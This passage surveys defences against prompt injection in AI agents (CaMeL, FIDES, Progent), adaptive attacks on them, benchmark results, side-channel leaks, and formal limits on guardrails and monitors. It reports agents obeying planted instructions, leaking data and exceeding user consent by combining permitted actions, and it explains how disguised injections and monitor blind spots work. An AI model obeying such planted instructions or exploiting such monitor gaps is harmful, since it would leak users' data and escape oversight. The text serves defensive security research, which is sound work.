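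The attacker can still get his own address into the program. Without labels, the fourth step would then send him the invoice, even though the program ran exactly as planned. Labels let a policy written in code check the call before it takes effect. The interpreter blocks the call because the attacker isn't among the invoice's permitted readers.

The reading model is still an interpretation step. CaMeL limits the damage from its wrong answers but doesn't make it more accurate. If Maria had asked to send her boss a summary of the email, the attacker could have distorted the summary, and the labels might have allowed it through.

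According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers report that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack covered by their assumptions succeeded. CaMeL was considerably more expensive to run because it needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

### Labels that follow the data in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft system that also labels data but lets the agent plan as it goes along. One label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and another lists its permitted readers. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another. The readers of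 a summary of both are then:

{Ana, Ben, Carl} ∩ {Ben, Carl, Dora} = {Ben, Carl}

Code applies two rules to tool calls. The agent may take an action with consequences only if untrusted data did not influence the decision, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls the second rule "permitted flow". On its own, this rule wouldn't stop a prompt injection from making the agent send an unwanted email, but it would keep private data from going to the wrong person.

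Under the first rule, an ordinary agent that reads one untrusted email can take no further action with consequences, because its whole conversation then counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables. The planning model receives only a variable's name, and can send questions about the contents to a separate model that has no tools.

Sometimes the planner needs the answer itself, such as when the user wants a calendar entry if any of her last three emails requests a meeting. FIDES can use constrained decoding to limit the separate model to yes or no, and the developer can allow an action that depends on that answer. An attacker may still cause a false calendar entry, but a yes or no cannot contain a new instruction.

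Costa and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without the rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with the rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

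On average, FIDES completed 50% of the tasks, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent under the same rules. Costa and colleagues emphasise this gain, which grew to 16 percentage points with OpenAI's o1. But the ordinary agent completed 84% without the rules, so protection still greatly reduced the number of tasks completed with GPT-4o.

By their count, no attack succeeded with the rules on, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without them. This result is partly due to how they set up the test. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. They also excluded some attacks that the benchmark had counted as successes, including those that only changed text and messages that the rules allowed. The test did not include the yes-or-no restriction.

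### Rules for each tool call in Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's design unchanged and puts a rule-based checkpoint between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive. The checkpoint runs as code and blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their main example, a user asks her agent to do whatever a to-do email requests. A language model uses her request to write the first rules, which allow only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of her recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model therefore proposes rules that let the agent read recent emails and post on Slack, and later limits the posts to the user's own account. One of the recent emails contains a prompt injection, an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the program blocks the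 call, and the agent still posts the summary.

The model that updates the rules also reads the planted instruction and might add a rule that permits the forwarding. Progent therefore compares every proposal with the current rules. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the rules P allow, the program automatically accepts new rules P′ only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

New rules can take effect without approval only if they allow nothing the old ones blocked. A solver checks this without using a model. An attacker therefore can't expand the agent's permissions without someone's approval, but might get the model to remove permissions that the task needs.

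On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the program approve every proposed extension automatically. The consent guarantee therefore gave no protection in this test, and the result mostly shows how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. When they kept the first rules throughout, the rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every extension, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of the updates were extensions, so asking a person might be practical for tasks like these.

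On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile tool results may lead the update process to loosen those rules.

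### An adaptive attack on Progent

Nasr and colleagues found that static benchmarks had made most of the twelve defences they studied look far stronger than they were, so Progent also needed an adaptive test. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on the model that updates Progent's rules, again with automatic approval, and the attack success rate rose only marginally.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the agent-security company LaunchSafe ran an independent test that has not been peer reviewed. They used a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. Their handmade attack presents the malicious action as a necessary step that the user has already authorised, to try to get the model to write a rule allowing it. The table gives mean attack success rates over three runs.

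| Application | No defence | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the mean attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded even less often, at 2.6%. That lower rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the instruction made it less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. In banking, the adaptive attack roughly doubled the success rate, though both rates were low. They describe the increase as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than either standard deviation they report.

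All three runs used the same eight tasks per application, so their similar results show that the experiment is repeatable but provide little evidence about other tasks. The attack also followed one fixed template, whereas Nasr and colleagues kept revising theirs. The LaunchSafe test included neither attacks calculated from the model's internals nor attacks that used only calls the rules already allowed. The second kind seems especially promising because it doesn't require the attacker to change the rules.

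Narisetty and colleagues reasonably call their result consistent with the claim that deterministic enforcement is harder to attack than a detector, but not proof of it. Progent also had substantial drawbacks in their test. Under the static attack, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks with Progent and 45.2% without it, and Progent required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

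*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) made the tasks harder instead of the attacks. All 60 of its tasks require the agent to change its plan based on what it finds, compared with only 6 of AgentDojo's 97. Each task also contains at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. The benchmark, which came out a few months before the LaunchSafe test, combines these tasks with prompt injections in 560 cases. It used a fixed, generic attack, so the results provide little evidence about adaptive attackers.

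| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks because it writes its program before the agent can find out what the task requires. Its perfect security record therefore has no practical value here. Progent can adapt its rules, but the model struggled to choose permissions from the larger set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until the rules blocked almost all useful actions. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. Some of the tasks might have succeeded if a user had answered questions.

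Li and colleagues consider MetaSecAlign, which trains the model itself, more practical. It completed 55% of the tasks, and 9.0% of attacks against it succeeded. But Nasr and colleagues defeated MetaSecAlign in 96% of cases once they adapted their attacks, so its advantage in AgentDyn may disappear against a determined attacker. A company whose agent performs a few predictable tasks would probably do better with a fixed plan. For a general assistant, none of these options looks satisfactory yet.

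### When the user is the attacker

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all treat the user's request as trusted. They are meant to stop prompt injection by third parties, not jailbreaks by the user. At the refund desk, the customer is the user. If he asks for money he isn't owed, CaMeL's planning model may write a program that pays him, and the labels will mark the instruction as coming from a trusted source. Trusting the user may also partly explain why Progent didn't reduce forbidden changes in the comparison with LeanGuard, where simulated customers sometimes requested such changes.

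The shop needs rules that don't depend on the customer's request. Progent also lets developers write fixed rules, and a call those rules forbid stays blocked whatever the user asks for. However, Progent's rules check only a tool's name and arguments. They could cap a refund at $149, but they couldn't look up the order date the way version A of the refund assistant does.

Honest users can also introduce an attack by accident. If Maria copies text from a malicious website into her request, the system will label the attacker's words as hers.

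### Wrong labels and hidden leaks

Narisetty and colleagues note that every such system depends on somebody labelling the data correctly at the start, and that none of the systems they surveyed specifies this labelling well enough. They report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer, though each forgotten label could then stop a legitimate task.

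Information can also leak without appearing in any message. Suppose an agent visits a web page only if the user's bank balance is below zero. The page's owner learns something about the balance from the visit. Computer scientists call this a side channel. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working side channels in their own system, one of which uses an error that the attacker triggers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, the language of CaMeL's programs, because features such as its error handling make information flows hard to analyse.

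FIDES also blocks only direct flows of data. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule, but it would essentially stop the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after using one that may read secrets. Few useful assistants could work under that restriction.

These defenses, like LeanGuard, also don't cover harmful text. For example, a planted instruction might make an assistant give its user a false new phone number for her bank, and she might then call the attacker. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers do too.

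### Machine-checked verdicts

Even defining when an agent is secure is hard. Noninterference, an old and very strict standard, requires that nothing an attacker observes depends on the user's private data. An assistant whose job includes telling people when its user is free for a meeting violates this standard, because its answers depend on the user's private calendar.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) proposed a more useful definition. It compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys planted instructions. The real agent is insecure if an attacker can tell apart two possible values of the user's private data by attacking it, but could not tell them apart using any input to the reference agent.

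Dongol applied the definition to 25 small model agents and checked the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program for verifying mathematics. The table gives some of the verdicts.

| Agent | Does prompt injection create an additional leak? |
|---|---|
| It summarises an email and can still fetch web pages afterwards | Yes |
| It summarises an email but loses web access as it reads it | No |
| It sends the calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, and an injection asks for the calendar | No |
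| It also holds a password-reset code, and an injection asks for the code | Yes |
| It gives up its sending tool after reading an untrusted email | Yes |
| It gives up its sending tool before reading an untrusted email | No |
| It may send one message of any content after the user approves a reply | Yes |
| It may send only the exact reply that the user approved | Only if the attacker can observe the timing of each step |

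In the calendar example, the agent obeys the planted instruction but still counts as secure, because the attacker could have got the calendar anyway by sending a genuine meeting request. The last two rows support LeanGuard's decision to tie each approval to one specific change. If an approval covers any message, an injection can use it to send private data, and the monitor will then block the reply that the user wanted to send.

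Dongol also proves that no injection creates an additional leak if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. This holds whatever the plan and however the model interprets the text. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call, and that the moment when the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. It covers an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

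A monitor that denies every call also passes Dongol's test, so developers must measure usefulness separately. The plan and the user's own inputs count as trusted here too. The definition covers only leaks, so an agent can still count as secure if a planted instruction makes it delete a file without revealing anything to the attacker.

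## The proof that any finite set of guardrails can be bypassed

Dongol's theorem covers every planted instruction of a certain kind, which no benchmark could do. But in June 2026, NIST announced a proof that seems to rule out such guarantees. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. His list of guardrails includes filters, classifiers, approval workflows and policy engines, so the claim should also apply to state machines.

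### Definitions and premises

Vassilev starts with an organisation's policy that its AI system should process acceptable prompts and block all others. The system is secure if attackers can't make it violate this policy. He calls every guardrail a "checker". Formally, a checker C takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and C(T, p) = 1 only if T is true and p is a proof that the checker can verify.

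The proof at first assumes that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. The policy then blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can keep lengthening a forbidden prompt with harmless sentences.

He also makes a less formal argument based on the ambiguity of language. A question about how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and the context may not show which. A finite set of rules has to handle an unlimited number of such wordings.

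### How the proof uses Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable, provided the system can express enough arithmetic and a program can list its rules. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the lengths of computer programs. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". This is false for a prompt that repeats one letter a million times, because a short program can print it. It tends to be true for long prompts without any pattern.
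2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, the statement must be true for some of them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. Someone could then write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
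4. The search program contains the number n, which takes up only about log₂ n bits, and a fixed amount of other code. If n is a million and the other code takes 10,000 bits, the program has about 10,020 bits. Yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program under a million bits can output.

This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any blocked prompt, even though it is true for infinitely many of them. Vassilev concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

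### From an unprovable truth to a jailbreak

The four steps closely follow Chaitin and are essentially sound, but they don't support the conclusion because they never show that a harmful prompt gets through. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without computing that length. The proof also covers only prompts that the policy already blocks, and its search program needs some way to list them.

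A guard that blocks every prompt shows the gap between Vassilev's theorem and the claim that any finite set of guardrails can be bypassed. The theorem is true of this guard, since there are still statements about program length that it can't verify. But nobody can jailbreak the system behind it, although blocking every prompt also makes that system useless.

Vassilev applies his theorem to all AI systems because they all compute, but extending it from formal systems to language models is an assumption. A classifier decides whether to block a message by calculating a score, not by proving a statement about the message. We therefore can't use the limits on what a checker can prove to predict which scores the classifier will get wrong.

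Vassilev gives a second theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can print every blocked prompt, so the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts this case as support for the theorem, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify. With finitely many prompts, a table could also in principle list the right decision for each one, though he points out that nobody has the resources to go through them all.

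His conclusion may still be true of today's chatbots. The better evidence for it comes from experiments such as the attacks by Nasr and colleagues on twelve published defences. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* overstates the claim by presenting it as a proven fact.

Vassilev's advice doesn't depend on the proof. According to NIST, he recommends that organisations use red teams to constantly look for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against each one found, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

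### Related results with clearer assumptions

No one seems to have published a direct objection to Vassilev's proof as of November 2026. The closest thing to a reply is *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a technical report from that month in which Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask when a guard can block every forbidden output and let every permitted one through. If the model can output any text, such a guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether an output violates it.

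A ban on certain phrases is decidable, and a simple state machine can enforce it perfectly, but a ban on programs that would delete a user's files is undecidable. Take any program Q that deletes nothing, and write a new program that runs Q and then deletes the files. The new program is harmful exactly when Q eventually finishes. An algorithm that recognised all harmful programs could determine whether any such Q finishes, which Alan Turing's 1936 work rules out. *LLM Censorship* (2023) used a related theorem to argue that no filter can reliably judge programs by their behaviour.

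When a policy is undecidable, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs. But Amer and colleagues stress that this doesn't make errors frequent, and a guard could still be very accurate in ordinary use. Attackers, however, look for the errors. Suppose one conversation in a thousand comes from an attacker, who gets an undeserved $149 refund half the time. The shop then loses at least 0.001 × 0.5 × $149, or about seven cents, per conversation, however well the guard handles honest customers.

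*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) contains another impossibility result, for defences that are wrapped around a model, preserve its usefulness and are continuous. Continuous roughly means that a tiny change in the input can't cause a sudden jump in the output. The output of a rule that compares a date with a deadline does jump, so the result doesn't obviously extend to state machines.

### Why a prompt can't force a forbidden transition

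For every language model, there may well be a prompt that makes it ignore its rules, but this doesn't imply that a prompt can make a state machine take a forbidden transition.

For example, the refund assistant has a rule that no refund goes out before the customer has logged in. Only the login system can move the state machine out of START, and every payment request has to pass through the machine.

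This rule holds for every input, by induction on the number of events. At the start, no refund has gone out. Suppose that none has gone out after k events and that the customer still hasn't logged in. Whatever she writes next, the model can only produce text or request an action. The machine rejects any refund request, and neither text nor a request changes its state. So no refund has gone out after k + 1 events either.

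The proof doesn't examine any prompts, so it doesn't matter that there are infinitely many or that their meaning is ambiguous. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out the proof, because it shows only that some truths are unprovable.

The same method works for larger policies. *Tether* (2026) describes a guard for agents with a test policy of 24 rules. A language model writes the proofs, and Lean, which LeanGuard's developers also used for their proof, checks them. The resulting theorem guarantees that seven safety conditions still hold after any finite sequence of allowed actions from any starting state.

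Dongol's theorem likewise grants that the model will ignore its rules, and still limits what the agent can leak.

Checking actions also avoids the problem with programs that delete files. No guard can tell from the text of every possible program whether it will delete something, but Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can stop every deletion when the program attempts it, without stopping any harmless program. The monitor must be able to see and prevent every action, and someone must specify in advance which actions count as deletions.

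The refund proof likewise fails if the attacker can change the login data or the agent can pay customers without going through the machine.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider of Cornell University worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before a violation. Such a monitor knows what has happened so far in the current run. It doesn't know what will happen later or what would have happened in a different run. A policy it can enforce must therefore meet three requirements:

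- The policy judges each run separately, without comparing it with others.
- Once a run has violated the policy, nothing that happens later can make the run acceptable.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of events.

Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. Informally, they require that some particular bad thing never happens.

Schneider describes these policies with "security automata", state machines that stop a program when they have no transition for its next step. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has one state for before the file is read and one for after, and the second has no transition for sending. Dongol's rule that an agent must give up its tools when it reads untrusted text works in much the same way.

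The rule "No refund before identification" is enforceable because any violation includes a refund without an earlier login, which the monitor can detect when the agent requests the refund.

A state machine can't enforce a promise that every customer who is entitled to a refund eventually gets one. However long a customer has waited, the refund might still come, so a violation is never certain. Schneider makes the same point about a seller who has taken a customer's money. A state machine can keep the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller may stop working.

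A monitor can't enforce some deadlines by stopping the program. "Nobody waits more than sixty seconds" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the program stops. Schneider also warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including hidden ways.

### Leaks that no single run reveals

Such a monitor also can't, in general, enforce a policy that nobody may infer a secret from the system's outputs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. It may tell other people when its user is free, but its answers must not depend on why she is busy at other times.

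Suppose she is busy on Monday and free on Tuesday and Thursday. The assistant offers Tuesday if Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting and Thursday if it is a confidential job interview. Both offers are true and permitted, but someone who knows this pattern can infer from the day offered whether the appointment is an interview.

The violation exists only in the difference between the two runs. Either run could come from an assistant that always offers the same day and leaks nothing. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore allow both. Pandey and colleagues prove that such a monitor detects no leaks of this kind, however intelligent it is. They also tested nine language models as judges, which almost always approved the actions when shown them one at a time but recognised the problem when shown both runs together.

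None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares one run with another. Comparing runs would help, but a language model's answers vary at random, so a comparison can provide only statistical evidence of a leak. The side channels that CaMeL's developers found in their own system raise the same difficulty.

A monitor could prevent these leaks by blocking all messages once the assistant has read the reasons for the user's appointments, but this would be as impractical as the stricter rule Costa and colleagues considered for FIDES.

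Some harmful combinations of permitted actions are visible within one run. In another test by Pandey and colleagues, an agent exceeded the user's consent by combining permitted actions in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action only with the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that considered the actions together stopped all the violations.

### When the rule depends on meaning

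How exact a rule is also depends on the facts it uses. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) imagines an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. One rule caps how much any recipient can get in a day. If the cap is $500 and a recipient has already received $400 that day, code can add the amounts and reject a further $149. Another rule forbids emailing personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Code can check the list, but deciding whether an email contains personal information takes judgment.

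Ray proves that monitors can enforce a precisely defined class of safety properties if they receive correct answers to such questions. If a fallible model supplies the answers, the guarantee is replaced by two error rates, which measure how often the monitor misses forbidden actions and how often it blocks harmless ones. Measuring these rates on ordinary emails doesn't show how often the model will err when an attacker rewords the text to mislead it.

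Vassilev's argument from ambiguity applies again to version B of the refund assistant. A misleading story can get a false answer from the model, and the state machine then makes a permitted transition.

No theorem shows that every judge of refund stories must be open to such deception. Amer and colleagues prove that a guard can't perfectly judge messages by their effect on the reader, but only for an imaginary reader who has unlimited time and carries out any program exactly. They say this isn't a theorem about persuasion. They also show that if outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists in principle, though there may be no practical way to find it.

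Adaptive attackers have defeated many real classifiers, which is the stronger reason for doubt. The policy itself may also be unclear. If a shop accepts late returns for "a good reason", two honest employees may disagree about whether a week in hospital qualifies. Without an agreed answer, no one could prove the judge correct.

Amer and colleagues recommend writing such policies in terms of a tolerable error rate for a stated use and kind of attacker. They suggest enforcing exact rules on actions instead. A shop could let a model judge customers' stories, accept that it will sometimes be wrong, and have code limit each account to $149 in exceptional refunds a year, whatever the customer says. This follows Vassilev's advice to limit the damage.
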